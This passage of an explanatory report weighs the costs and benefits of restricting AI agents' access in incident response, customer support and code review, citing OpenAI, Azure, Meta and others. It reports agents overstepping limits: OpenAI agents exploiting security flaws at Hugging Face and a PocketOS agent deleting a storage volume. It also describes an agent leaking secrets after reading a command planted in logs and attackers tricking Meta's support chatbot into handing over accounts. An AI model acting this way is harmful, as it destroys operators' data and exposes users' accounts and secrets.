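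OpenAI's engineers also use an agent for diagnosis. *How Ultrafast cut incident investigation from hours to minutes at OpenAI*, published in October 2026, reports that a high-speed mode of the company's Codex agent has become the default for incident response. Engineers use it to investigate several possible causes at once, which is useful during an outage because testing theories one at a time is slow. OpenAI describes the agent as a copilot that helps the engineer in charge. The "hours to minutes" in the title refers only to investigation time, so it does not mean that service was restored that much sooner.

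Fast investigation helps only if it finds the right cause. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds that Claude reads logs and traces far better than people do but still struggles to tell causes from correlations. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference, Palcuie (2026) concludes that automated systems cannot yet replace human judgement.

At the shop, for example, the database might become busy just as checkout slows down. The database could be too small, or a fault in the delivery program could be slowing checkout, leading customers to reload the page and keep the database busy with extra requests. Database load and checkout times would rise together in the logs either way, so an agent could wrongly blame the database and propose a larger one. An engineer could find the cause by undoing the latest change to the delivery program and checking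 whether the database load falls. That test needs write access, so an agent with read-only access has to ask someone to run it.

### OpenAI's automated fixes for slowdowns

*How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast*, published by OpenAI on 19 November 2026, describes a more automated system for dealing with performance regressions (changes that make a service slower). *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026) combines figures from that post with others that OpenAI gave VentureBeat. The figures cover just over three months.

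| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Investigations | More than 1,700 |
| Investigations that found a cause | More than 600 |
| Cases that reached a proposed fix | About 400 |
| Released fixes that matched an agent's suggestion or drew on one | About 50 |
| Released fixes exactly as Codex wrote them | About 15 |

When an alert opens a task, an agent investigates, and a separate Codex session then tries to disprove the diagnosis. According to Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026), this reviewer sends back about a quarter of diagnoses. If the diagnosis survives, an agent writes a fix, which goes through a similar review before an engineer decides whether to release it. Another agent later checks whether the service has returned to its earlier speed, and the case stays open if it has not fully recovered.

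OpenAI also checked 100 suggested causes by hand and judged 70 of them correct. The other 30 were unfinished or left the link between cause and slowdown partly unproven, which is the weakness Palcuie described. If the 100 were a random sample, the true share of correct causes would probably be between 60% and 79%, but OpenAI has not explained how it chose them.

The success rate may be higher than 15 out of 400, or about 4%, because some of the other proposals may still be waiting for review, and engineers may have rewritten sound proposals to suit the rest of the code. But OpenAI acknowledges that fixing problems has been harder than diagnosing them. Some proposals were more complicated than necessary, and others introduced new problems. If the agents had released every fix themselves, those new problems would have reached ChatGPT.

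OpenAI also says that waiting for an engineer may now be the bottleneck. The agents run about 17 investigations a day and can produce results faster than the team can read them, so the system groups related cases and ranks them by estimated impact. The team is exploring whether agents could identify low-risk changes and eventually release them without human involvement. This would extend the risk-based sorting described in the previous section to code changes.

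Most of these fixes would come too late to help in an outage. When a new release breaks checkout, engineers usually restore the previous version first and correct the code once customers can buy again. An agent that writes poor fixes might still be good at recognising which release to undo, but the published figures do not measure that skill.

### Network agents that act on their own

Microsoft's Azure has given agents more freedom in running its cloud network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system whose agents diagnose and repair faults in routers, switches, firewalls and load balancers, which spread requests over several servers. The agents handle approved kinds of fault without human involvement.

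Four agents divide the work:

1. An intake agent classifies the fault and decides whether the system can handle it.
2. A planning agent chooses a repair and sets out what would count as success and when to stop.
3. An execution agent records the device's current state and makes the changes one at a time, checking the results as it goes.
4. A verification agent tests the device and watches it for a set period. If the repair fails, the system automatically restores the earlier state.

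Before each repair, the system estimates the blast radius by checking which customers depend on the device, whether other devices can carry its traffic, and whether other work in progress could make a failure worse. If the estimate is above a set limit, the system blocks the repair and calls a person. Other limits cover how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once.

The agents also earn autonomy in stages. At the lowest level they only suggest repairs, then they act with approval, and later they act alone on approved kinds of fault. If they fail too often on one kind of fault, the system automatically moves them to a lower level for that kind. A rise in failures across all kinds can return the whole system to only suggesting repairs. After one bad router repair, the company could therefore restrict router repairs without restricting the agents' other work.

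Malik reports that when the fault was well understood, the agents resolved over 90% of incidents without human help. They handled these incidents about a hundred times faster, in minutes rather than hours. In under 5% of cases, the agents acted when no action was needed, and none of those actions had effects visible to customers.

These results support giving agents write access for familiar network faults, but the exact size of the benefit is unclear. The paper does not report the number of incidents, the length of the trial or the average times behind the comparison. The agents also handled the faults that Microsoft understood best, so if the human average included harder ones, part of the hundredfold improvement would come from the difference in difficulty. A rate of under 5% could still mean many needless repairs in a network with millions of devices, though being able to undo them makes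 this less serious.

Networks also suit autonomous repair better than many other systems. Companies build them with spare devices, so an agent can often take a faulty router out of service while another carries the traffic. An agent can also restore a router's saved configuration in full, which it could not do with a shop's deleted orders. Malik argues that the design would work for storage and applications too, but the results come only from networks. Even in networks, people still have to handle unusual faults and those that extend into other systems.

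### When asking a person saves time

In the four arrangements above, the diagnosis was assumed to be correct. If the agent is sometimes wrong, an approval gate can shorten the average outage, because an engineer may stop a useless repair before the agent tries it.

Let *e* be the chance that the agent's diagnosis is wrong, and *d* the extra minutes that a wrong repair adds by making the fault worse. An agent working alone takes 22 minutes when it is right. When it is wrong, it finds out at minute 22 and calls an engineer, who needs 63 minutes plus *d*. The average is

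22 + *e* × (63 + *d*)

With an approval gate and an engineer who gets the call when the alarm fires, a correct diagnosis leads to a repair in 27 minutes. If the engineer recognises a wrong one during the 5-minute review, the new investigation adds 45 minutes. The average is

27 + 45 × *e*

The agent working alone is faster on average only if *e* is below 5 / (18 + *d*). If the engineer is called only after the diagnosis, the gate takes 10 minutes longer and the limit rises to 15 / (18 + *d*).

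| Extra delay from a wrong repair | Highest error rate at which the agent alone is faster, if the engineer gets the call at the alarm | The same, if the call comes after the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 31% |
| 60 minutes | 6% | 19% |

About 30% of diagnoses fell short in OpenAI's manual review. If that share were wrong, an approval gate with an early call would be slightly faster than the agent alone, even if wrong repairs did no harm. The rate of needless repairs in Azure's network was under 5%. If diagnoses were wrong at that rate, the agent alone would be faster in every row. Neither figure measures *e* exactly, because some of OpenAI's 30 diagnoses may only have been incomplete, and a network agent can also choose the wrong repair for a real fault.

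The calculation favours the gate by assuming that the engineer catches every wrong diagnosis. An engineer who has just woken up and approves nearly everything will add 5 minutes and catch few mistakes. The calculation also includes only time. If a wrong repair could destroy data, an approval gate may be justified even if it makes the average outage longer.

Before a company gives an agent write access, it can estimate *e* from its own records by letting the agent investigate each incident with read-only access and comparing its diagnosis with the cause that engineers eventually confirm. It should do this separately for each kind of fault, because an agent that is nearly always right about full disks may often be wrong about slow databases.

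### Emergency access

Emergency access lets a company keep an agent read-only most of the time and widen its permissions only during an incident. At the shop, the on-call engineer could declare an incident on checkout and give the agent a credential that grants extra access for 30 minutes and then expires automatically. The agent could use it to restart checkout, restore earlier settings and return to the previous version, but it still could not delete anything.

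If the engineer grants this access before the diagnosis is ready, checkout works again after 22 minutes instead of 27. This saves more time when a repair takes several changes. Six 5-minute approvals add 30 minutes, while a single grant adds at most 5. However, the engineer has to approve a set of actions before knowing which of them the agent will take.

During an outage, an engineer may give an agent an administrator's role because that is quicker than working out which permissions it needs. The organization can avoid this by preparing a small set of permissions for each important system in advance, allowing only reversible actions. It should also test each set beforehand so that a missing permission doesn't delay the response.

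If the agent's access expires halfway through a repair, the system may end up in a worse state than before. Before starting a change that it cannot safely interrupt, the agent should therefore check how much time remains, and the engineer should be able to extend the time limit.

An attacker may also exploit the wider access. In slides for a 2026 USENIX conference, Budichenko describes an agent that leaks secrets such as passwords after reading a command planted in the logs. An attacker who can also cause an outage could plant the command, cause the outage, and wait for the company to widen the agent's access. Even read-only access carries some of this risk if the agent can read secrets and send messages outside the company.

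Emergency access can become routine. If 30 alarms a week each give the agent an hour of write access, and the hours don't overlap, the agent has write access for 30 of the week's 168 hours, or about 18% of the time. The organization has then, in effect, made write access part of the agent's normal work without deciding to. Counting those hours every month would reveal the problem. If the agent keeps needing the same harmless permission, the organization might grant it permanently and keep emergency access for rarer cases.

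The login system can also fail in an outage, and then nobody can grant access. Companies need a separate way in for that case. Reserving it for people makes sense because it has to bypass many of the usual checks.

Good records let investigators review emergency access afterwards. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) lists what to keep for every action by an agent: the information the agent saw, the rules in force, the model version, the explanations the agent rejected, the action and the result. The rules in force matter especially for emergency access because they change during the incident. Without a record of them, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had exceeded its permissions or an engineer had just widened them. The record should also include who granted the access, for what, and when it ended.

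There appear to be no public figures on how often companies give agents emergency access or how often it causes harm.

### Agents as first responders

With emergency access, a person still decides when the agent may act. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues in *On-Call is Now Theatre* that agents should respond to alarms first and call a person only when they meet something new. He would put agents "in the worst on-call rotation imaginable" and give them a tool to call an engineer, who would start with the evidence the agent had already gathered. Tane doubts that most teams will do this.

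This would save a lot of time on familiar faults, because nobody would have to wait for an engineer or get up at night to fix a full disk. Vendors have begun to sell something similar. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that NeuBird has introduced a product that makes its agent the incident commander. The agent directs everyone else's work and brings people in when it needs their judgement. NeuBird says some customers received millions of alerts a day before they signed up, and one had a chat channel of 900 people just for sorting incidents. Sorting that many alerts is a good use for an agent, but it doesn't require write access. Stevens gives no measured results for the new product.

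Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and resolve many incidents successfully. But in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) warns about incidents that an agent tries and fails to fix, making them worse before people step in. Those people then have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and how the two interact. Hochstein also imagines engineers struggling against agents that keep making changes during the response.

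Hochstein argues that an agent must be complex to handle many kinds of fault, and that this complexity makes its behaviour hard to predict when something goes wrong. He cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as examples of automation contributing to disasters. He also points to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which exploited unknown security flaws to reach their goal, an approach a colleague would have seen as unreasonable. He expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

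Hochstein describes a possible future incident, and the Hugging Face agents were doing a very different job from restarting a checkout program. But the PocketOS agent did much the same on a small scale when it tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume.

Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise an incident it can't handle. Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising this, because the agent decides when to call someone. Malik's system estimates its own confidence and uses statistics to detect unfamiliar faults, but the paper does not report how many unfamiliar faults it missed. That number would be a better measure of how safe agents are as first responders than the share of routine faults they fix.

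The circuit breaker in Podala Narasimha's design calls for help whether or not the agent thinks it needs any. Suppose each attempted repair at the shop takes 8 minutes, including the check, and an engineer takes 10 minutes to respond to a call. If the agent tries three repairs before it calls anyone, the engineer arrives at minute 48. If the circuit breaker triggers after the first failed repair, the engineer arrives at minute 32 and has one change to understand instead of three. The engineer also needs the off switch and a list of the agent's changes.

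Undoing the agent's changes would help, but it may not return the system to its original state. If the agent restarted checkout and thousands of customers then resubmitted their orders, restoring the old settings would not remove the duplicates.

### Keeping engineers in practice

Engineers who rarely handle routine incidents will find Hochstein's hard incident even harder. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that the average time to restore will fall as agents take over routine incidents, but that complex incidents will take much longer. Engineers learn how their systems behave and fail by handling routine incidents. Kalache draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes away the practice operators need but leaves them responsible for the abnormal cases.

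An average could hide this loss. Suppose a company has 90 routine incidents a year that take 40 minutes each and 10 complex ones that take 120 minutes each. The average is 48 minutes. If agents cut the routine incidents to 10 minutes but the complex ones double to 240, the average still falls to 33 minutes. The company should therefore track complex incidents separately.

Kalache compares on-call engineers with airline pilots, who practise rare failures in simulators. US rules require captains to have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months. As an example of what can go wrong, Kalache cites TransAsia Airways flight 235, which lost thrust from its right engine shortly after take-off. It could have continued on the left engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and the aircraft crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The crew belonged to a profession that trains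 in simulators, so practice does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

Kalache recommends simulated incidents for engineers too. His employer, Rootly, offers one with Uptime Labs. An engineer directs the response to an outage at an imaginary online shop, while language models play the chief executive and support staff. This can teach people to communicate and stay organised under pressure, but it teaches them less about the weak points of their own company's software, which may change every week. To learn about those, a team could deliberately break a copy of its own system, or have an engineer work through some routine incidents without seeing the agent's diagnosis.

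Kalache offers no measurements of lost skill, and his employer benefits if companies buy simulations. The skill loss he describes is still plausible, and a team could test for it by timing the same engineers on practice faults twice a year.

Read-only access does little to preserve these skills. The engineer still chooses the repair and may carry it out, but the agent does the investigation, which takes the most practice. Reading a finished diagnosis is easier than producing one, and Kalache argues that watching or hearing an explanation is no substitute for doing the work.

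Lost practice also makes outages longer when a company withdraws an agent after a failure. The estimate of a 63-minute outage without an agent was based on an engineer diagnosing the fault in 45 minutes. If diagnosis takes 70 minutes after a year of relying on the agent, the outage lasts 88 minutes, and the company discovers this just after it has switched the agent off. Regular exercises without the agent would show the company how long its engineers need.

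## Effects on customer support and everyday engineering

Outages are rare. On ordinary days, an agent that lacks a permission passes its work to a person, who may be busy with something else. Each handover adds little delay, but a large support desk may have hundreds a day.

### One failed order

Suppose a customer of the online shop pays $60 and never gets a confirmation. The checkout program took the payment and passed the order to the delivery program, which rejected it because the address was too long. The customer complains in the shop's chat, where an agent answers.

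| Step | Access the agent needs | Who takes over without it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order and the payment | Read customer records | A support worker |
| Find out why the order failed | Read production logs | An engineer, because support staff usually can't see the logs |
| Shorten the address and place the order again | Write: change this customer's orders | A support worker |
| Make the delivery program accept long addresses | Write: change code or settings | An engineer, though the customer need not wait for this |

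The customer's wait depends mainly on the queues for people. Assume that a request waits 30 minutes for a support worker each time it needs one, and 4 hours for an engineer. Assume also that:

- the agent needs 2 minutes to read the records, 1 minute to read the logs and 1 minute to place the order again;
- a support worker needs 6 minutes to look up the order and 3 minutes to place it again;
- an engineer needs 15 minutes to search the logs.

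| What the agent may do | Customer's wait | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Read records and logs, and change the order | 4 minutes | None |
| Read records and logs | 36 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Read records only | 4 hours 50 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Nothing | 5 hours 24 minutes | 24 minutes |

Removing write access makes this customer wait 32 minutes longer. Removing access to the logs as well adds more than four hours, because the request then has to go to an engineer and back. These times are invented, but log access would matter most at any company where engineers take much longer than support staff to reach a request. For simpler requests, such as changing a delivery date, nobody needs the logs, so only the loss of write access lengthens the wait.

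The shop could give the agent a tool that takes an order number and returns only the error for that order, instead of opening all its logs to a program that talks to customers.

Support agents also face a risk that most operations agents don't, because anyone can write to them, including people pretending to be another customer. The usual protection is to let the agent see and change only the signed-in customer's account. This doesn't work for customers who can't sign in, so account recovery is one of the hardest jobs to give an agent.

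### Meta withdraws an account-recovery tool

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave an AI assistant customer support work. Its *Customer support* page offers "Solutions, not just suggestions", including password resets. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta designed the assistant to replace human staff for routine account recovery.

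From 17 April 2026, attackers used it to take over Instagram accounts. They asked for a password reset link and gave their own email address, and the system sent the link there. The method worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people as affected. The true number may be somewhat lower, because Meta told Nebraska that the figure it gave for that state was an upper bound and that some of the resets may have been legitimate.

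Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the company discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the recovery tool the same day. Meta also cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. It promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would fix the check that compares the address a person gives with the one on the account. The Next Web reports that two days after Meta disabled the tool, more users complained of losing their accounts, although some of them may only then have noticed an earlier theft.

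*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes hackers tricking the chatbot. Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. The cause affects what Meta has to fix before the tool can return. If the model was too easy to trick, Meta would have to make it harder to fool, which is difficult to verify. If the fault was a missing check on email addresses, engineers can fix and test it like any other software bug. Meta's explanation is plausible, because comparing two email addresses doesn't require a language model. But Meta also chose to connect the assistant to password resets without making sure that this check worked.

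Meta has not published how the withdrawal affected its users. The letter leaves out how many people had been using the tool, how long they waited afterwards and whether staff took over their requests. The alternative to the tool was probably slow. Recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to thecybersecguru.com, a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). People whose accounts had been stolen told 404 Media that they could not reach a human at all (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*).

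In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta had promoted the assistant as responding in under five seconds. That is the time to a first reply, and some users may have needed much longer to get their accounts back, so the difference between five seconds and several weeks is not the delay caused by the withdrawal.

Meta could have imposed a narrower restriction by letting the tool send links only to the address already on the account. Most people who had forgotten a password could still have used it. It would not have worked for people who had also lost access to their old email address, who need the most help, so Meta would have had to offer them staff support or another way to prove their identity.

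Other companies have published even less. Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper, took its support agent offline after the agent gave a customer false information. CX Foundation (2026) reports that the company found and addressed the cause, and was still deciding what role AI should have in support. According to Fortune, the payment company Klarna reversed its plan to replace all its human support staff in early 2025, after complaints about its chatbot. That decision was about staffing, so it doesn't show what happens when a company keeps an agent but limits its access.

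No company appears to have publicly reported how limiting a support agent affected waiting times, escalations and staffing. This is surprising because many companies in Sinch's survey had withdrawn a customer-facing agent, and support software usually records waiting times and escalations. A company measuring the effects of such limits should also count customers who get in touch again about the same problem. Otherwise, an agent that closes requests without solving them looks fast, and replacing it with people looks more expensive than it is.

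### Suggestions without write access

There is better evidence on whether an AI system can help support staff without changing anything itself. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that gave some of them an AI assistant earlier than others, which let the researchers compare workers with and without it in the same period. The assistant suggested replies during conversations, and the worker decided whether to use them.

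Customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. About 1,300 of the workers studied had access to the assistant, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary of the research. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and gave better answers, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave older figures, which many articles still quote, of 14% on average and 34% for new and less skilled workers.

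If an AI assistant had made a shop's ten support workers 15% more productive, the shop would need about one and a half extra workers to do the same work without it. New staff would lose the most productivity. The shop might need less extra help than that, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found evidence that workers learn from the assistant, and they could keep what they had learned.

The study therefore supports keeping an agent's suggestions when a company revokes the agent's write access. It doesn't measure what the company loses by revoking that access, because it compares suggestions with no AI at all. Measuring that loss would require comparing workers who receive suggestions with an agent that also carries them out. The study's first draft dates from April 2023, so the assistant was much weaker than current models. Newer models may help experienced staff more, or they may resolve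 so many requests alone that companies would give up more by limiting them to suggestions than they would have then.

### What happens to engineers' time

The largest set of measurements on engineering work comes from Faros, which sells software for analysing how teams work. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. For each team, it compares the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI tools with the two quarters when the most did. *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) contains a newer analysis of the latest 12 months.

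| Change from low to high AI use | March 2026 analysis | Newer analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged without any review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of a change | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Time a task spends in progress | +225.2% | +50.7% |
| Time a task spends in testing | +33.7% | +300.6% |
| Incidents per merged change | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | +125.4% |

A colleague usually reviews a change before it is added to the team's shared code. The March analysis also found that the median wait for a review to begin rose by 156.6%, so a change that used to wait 4 hours would wait more than 10. Tasks spent 81.8% longer in stages where nobody was working on them. Developers also had more to switch between, because each dealt with 67.4% more proposed changes a day.

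The 31.3% figure is the increase in unreviewed changes, not the share of all changes that went unreviewed. If 10% of changes went unreviewed before, a 31.3% increase in that share would bring it to about 13%. But Faros writes of "31% more" unreviewed changes, which suggests that the figure measures their number rather than their share. If it does measure their number, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13%, from 10% to 11.3% in this example, because developers were also merging 16.2% more changes overall.

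The incident figures don't fit together well. If each merged change caused more than three times as many incidents, and developers merged more changes, monthly incidents should have roughly quadrupled, but Faros reports a rise of 57.9%. This is probably because the two figures come from different groups of companies, since Faros included any measure with data from at least six companies. In the newer analysis, the rise in incidents per change is far smaller. Faros interprets this as a sign that quality has stabilised, but it could also be due to the different period. A company should not use any one of these numbers to predict its own incident rate.

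New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 technology managers and executives in the United States for *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026). All worked at organisations that use AI to write software. Of these, 86% said that senior staff now spent more time fixing code, 78% reported more production incidents, and 62% said their teams often or always trusted AI-written code enough to release it without checking every line. The results don't show how large the increases were, so the 86% could include anything from ten extra minutes a week to ten extra hours.

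The Undo survey of engineering leaders, whose incident figures appear earlier, also supports this. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), AI agents have made writing code faster, and the main bottleneck is now debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo sells debugging software, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

Faros, New Relic and Undo all measured AI coding in general, and none of them compared a company before and after it restricted an agent. In the March analysis, agents opened fewer than 1% of changes on their own initiative. Only 5% of New Relic's respondents confined "vibe coding" (having AI write software from plain-language requests, often with little inspection of the code) to systems outside production, and none banned it. If these companies do lose time to repairs, that is closer to an effect of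 having few limits than an effect of imposing them.

*The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) points out that neither Faros nor New Relic links a reviewed change to its later failure. Their figures therefore can't show whether a review would have caught the fault.

The Faros data is still useful to a company planning to add approvals because it shows that reviewers may already have more work than they can handle. The queue calculation in the section on approval rules showed how sharply waits rise when reviewers are nearly fully occupied. The blogger apenwarr argues that every layer of review makes work ten times slower, so a half-hour fix would take 5 hours with one review and 50 hours with two. This rule of thumb isn't based on measurements, and it describes the total time until the fix is finished, most of which is waiting.

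### Automatic checks on ordinary changes

Some companies have published figures on checks that need no human reviewer. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, uses an AI reviewer to apply its engineering standards. According to Hyrax (2026), it flagged about 250,000 violations in four months and blocked 16,000 merges, or roughly 130 a day. The time lost depends on how many of those blocks were mistaken and how long engineers spent on them, which Hyrax does not report.

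When Cloudflare introduces a standard, a violation at first produces only a warning and later blocks the merge. A company could use the same method to estimate the burden of restricting an agent. For two weeks, it would log every action that the new rule would have stopped, but let the action proceed if someone could undo it. Engineers would then mark which logged actions deserved to be stopped. The company could use the results to calculate a false-alarm rate and forecast the extra work before the rule delayed anyone.

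Stripe, a payment company, relies on undoing bad releases. According to paddo, it released new versions of its payment software 5,978 times in one year and automatically withdrew 1,100 of them for failing checks, while keeping the service available more than 99.999% of the time. Stripe has not said how many of those withdrawals were false alarms, paddo notes. A false alarm is less disruptive here than with an approval gate, because no reviewer has to stop working when the release goes out. But an automatic withdrawal can't restore a deleted order or recover a wrongly sent refund.

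### Senior engineers pay more than their share

Restrictions often make one person's work faster or safer by making more work for someone else. A developer whose agent writes five changes in a morning saves time, but someone else has to read all five. That person is often a senior engineer, because companies tend to let only experienced staff approve risky changes.

Faros argues that AI-written code makes this worse because it follows the team's style and looks competent, so its faults are in the logic, where a quick reading misses them. To find them, the reviewer has to work out what problem the change was meant to solve. The argument is plausible, but Faros presents it as its own view, and its published review times are not specific to senior engineers. New Relic's 86% does concern senior staff, but it is based on managers' impressions of how they spend their time.

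Suppose agents at the shop submit 40 changes a day, each change needs a 10-minute review, and only the two senior engineers who know the shop's systems best may approve them. If they split the reviews evenly, each spends 200 minutes a day reviewing. If the changes arrive one at a time and it takes 5 minutes to get back into other work after each review, each engineer loses another 100 minutes. Reviews then take up 5 hours of each engineer's 8-hour day.

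The shop could ask its reviewers to review changes in two batches a day. This would save most of the time lost to switching between tasks, but a change submitted just after the morning batch would wait until the afternoon. The shop could also let all eight of its engineers approve routine changes, which would reduce reviewing to 50 minutes each. Junior engineers would learn the systems by reviewing, though they might miss more faults. This arrangement fits DORA's advice to use reviewers from the same team.

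Faros opposes adding reviewers and stricter gates. It says companies should instead make AI tools write better code by giving them the company's standards and tests, and it sells products for doing so. It still wants every change to pass some review, by a person or an agent, and reserves human review for security and other high-risk systems. Better code would reduce reviewers' work, but it would do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong database, because that agent may not have written any code.

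### How staff may get around a restriction

An engineer who loses access to the company's agent still has the same work to finish, and may find another way to use AI. The easiest way is to run a coding agent on a laptop under the engineer's own login. A support worker with a long queue might paste a customer's complaint, including the address and payment details, into a personal chatbot account. Reviewers can also get around a review requirement by approving everything.

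These workarounds can leave a company less safe than it was before the restriction, because they may replace an agent that has its own limited account with one that has all of an engineer's permissions, as Kiro did at AWS.

There appear to be no public figures on how often staff do this after a restriction, but there are reasons to expect it. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* describes a study of AI-assisted programming by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. So many developers opted out that METR considered a controlled comparison nearly impossible, because those most enthusiastic about AI would no longer work without it. The article also reports that Anthropic's engineers estimated AI made them 50% more productive. Someone who believes that will expect a complete ban to cut their output by a third, even if the estimate is wrong.

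Refusing to join a study is very different from breaking a company's rules, and many engineers would comply. But people do skip controls that slow them down. The engineer behind Amazon's 5 March outage, for example, deployed a change outside the formal process.

The best way to keep staff from connecting private agents is probably to leave them an approved tool that does most of what they need. An engineer who can ask a read-only agent to search production logs has less reason to connect a private one. If the company must prevent an action, it also has to narrow engineers' own permissions or require a second person's approval, whoever runs the command. It can look for private agents by comparing logs from before and after the restriction. If the official agent's activity stops and one engineer's account starts issuing hundreds of commands an hour, that engineer is probably running an agent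 through the account.

### Whether limits make wider use possible

Restrictions can take useful work away from agents, but some argue that without them many managers would allow no agents at all. Whiteley (2026), who heads Coder, says in *Why AI coding agents keep stalling before production* that agents need governance controls before they can reach production. In December, Coder's president, Josh Epstein, told an audience at AWS re:Invent that AI-written software was arriving faster than many companies could test, review and release it, and that this put particular pressure on regulated organisations (EconoTimes, *Coder Says Coding Agents Are Moving Faster Than Enterprise Oversight*). Coder sells companies controlled environments for developers and agents, so both executives have a commercial interest in the problem they describe.

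Laycock (2026) makes a similar point in *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?* She is chief technology officer at Thoughtworks and doesn't sell such controls, though her company does sell software consulting. She was surprised that many excellent developers hesitated to rely fully on coding agents, and she attributes their caution to knowing that finished software may still not work in production. If she is right, limits that protect production could win over the engineers whose support a company most needs.

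By this argument, the effect of a restriction depends on what the company would do without it. In the failed order, the customer waits 32 minutes longer with a read-only agent than with one that has write access. But if a manager will never grant write access, the only alternative to a read-only agent is no agent, and compared with that, the read-only agent saves 4 hours and 48 minutes.

The strongest support comes from the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which engineers preferred to give agents read-only or clearly limited access. The engineers said what they would accept, but the researchers did not test whether companies used agents more once limits were in place.

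Figures from Vercel, a web host, are also consistent with the argument. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of about six million deployments a day, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these, paddo notes, were previews, which are trial versions that customers don't see. Companies may let agents deploy previews freely because a bad one does no harm. Agents may also just need a lot of previews to check their work.

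New Relic's survey counts against the argument that companies need strict limits before they start using AI. Its respondents had adopted AI-written code on a large scale, and 95% permitted vibe coding for production services, although most of their teams often skipped line-by-line checks. These companies may not be typical, because New Relic surveyed only organisations that already used AI for software and so left out any that had refused because they lacked controls. The argument is most convincing for banks, hospitals and other organisations that have to justify each system to a regulator, and least convincing for software companies whose engineers already use agents every day.

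## Deciding when to give access back

A restriction that made sense on the day of a failure may do more harm than good three months later. By then the company has usually fixed the immediate cause and has records of how much approval work and delay the restriction creates. It can weigh these against the harm the restriction is still likely to prevent.

### Comparing prevented damage with costs

The net benefit of a restriction over one month is

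*f* × *N* × *p* × *L* − (*N* × *c* + *I* × *t* × *m* + *W*)

The part before the minus sign is the damage that the restriction prevents, and the part in brackets is what it costs.

- *N* is the number of changes the agent proposes in the month.
- *p* is the share of those changes that would cause serious damage.
- *L*, *f* and *c* are the same as in the earlier rule for approval gates: the average loss from one harmful change, the share of harmful changes stopped, and the cost of one approval.
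- *I* is the number of incidents the restriction delays, *t* is the extra minutes in each, and *m* is the cost of one minute of outage.
- *W* is the value of work that the agent would have done and that nobody now does.

Approval logs and incident records supply most of these numbers. Serious failures are rare, so *p* and *L* are the hardest to estimate. In customer support, *W* is also hard to estimate because published data is lacking.

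In an invented example, the online shop's agent makes 400 changes a month, and 1 in 2,000 causes $150,000 of damage. The expected loss is $30,000 a month, although the shop would lose nothing in most months and $150,000 about once every five months. Requiring approval for every change catches 60% of the harmful ones, which saves an expected $18,000 a month. Engineers spend 80 hours a month on approvals at $120 an hour, or $24 per change. Approval also adds 15 minutes to each of 10 incidents, at $200 a minute. The agent's other work continues as before, so *W* is zero.

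The shop could instead let the agent take reversible actions without approval during incidents. Suppose these actions can resolve 8 of the 10 incidents.

| Per month | Approval for every change | Reversible emergency actions exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented | $18,000 | About $18,000 |
| Approval work | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Incident delay | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost | $39,600 | $15,600 |
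| Net result | Loss of $21,600 | Gain of $2,400 |

Requiring approval for every action costs more than it saves here, mainly because it prolongs outages. With the exemption, approval saves slightly more than it costs. If reviewers caught 50% of harmful changes instead of 60%, approval would prevent $15,000 of damage and the shop would lose $600 a month. The table also assumes that the exempt actions do almost no harm. If reviewing them would have prevented more than about 13% of the $18,000 in damage, approval with the exemption would no longer save money.

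The answer also depends on the failure rate and the size of the loss. This table shows how much damage approval would prevent each month if it still caught 60% of harmful changes.

| Share of changes that are harmful | $15,000 per failure | $150,000 per failure | $1.5 million per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $7,200 | $72,000 | $720,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $1,800 | $18,000 | $180,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $360 | $3,600 | $36,000 |

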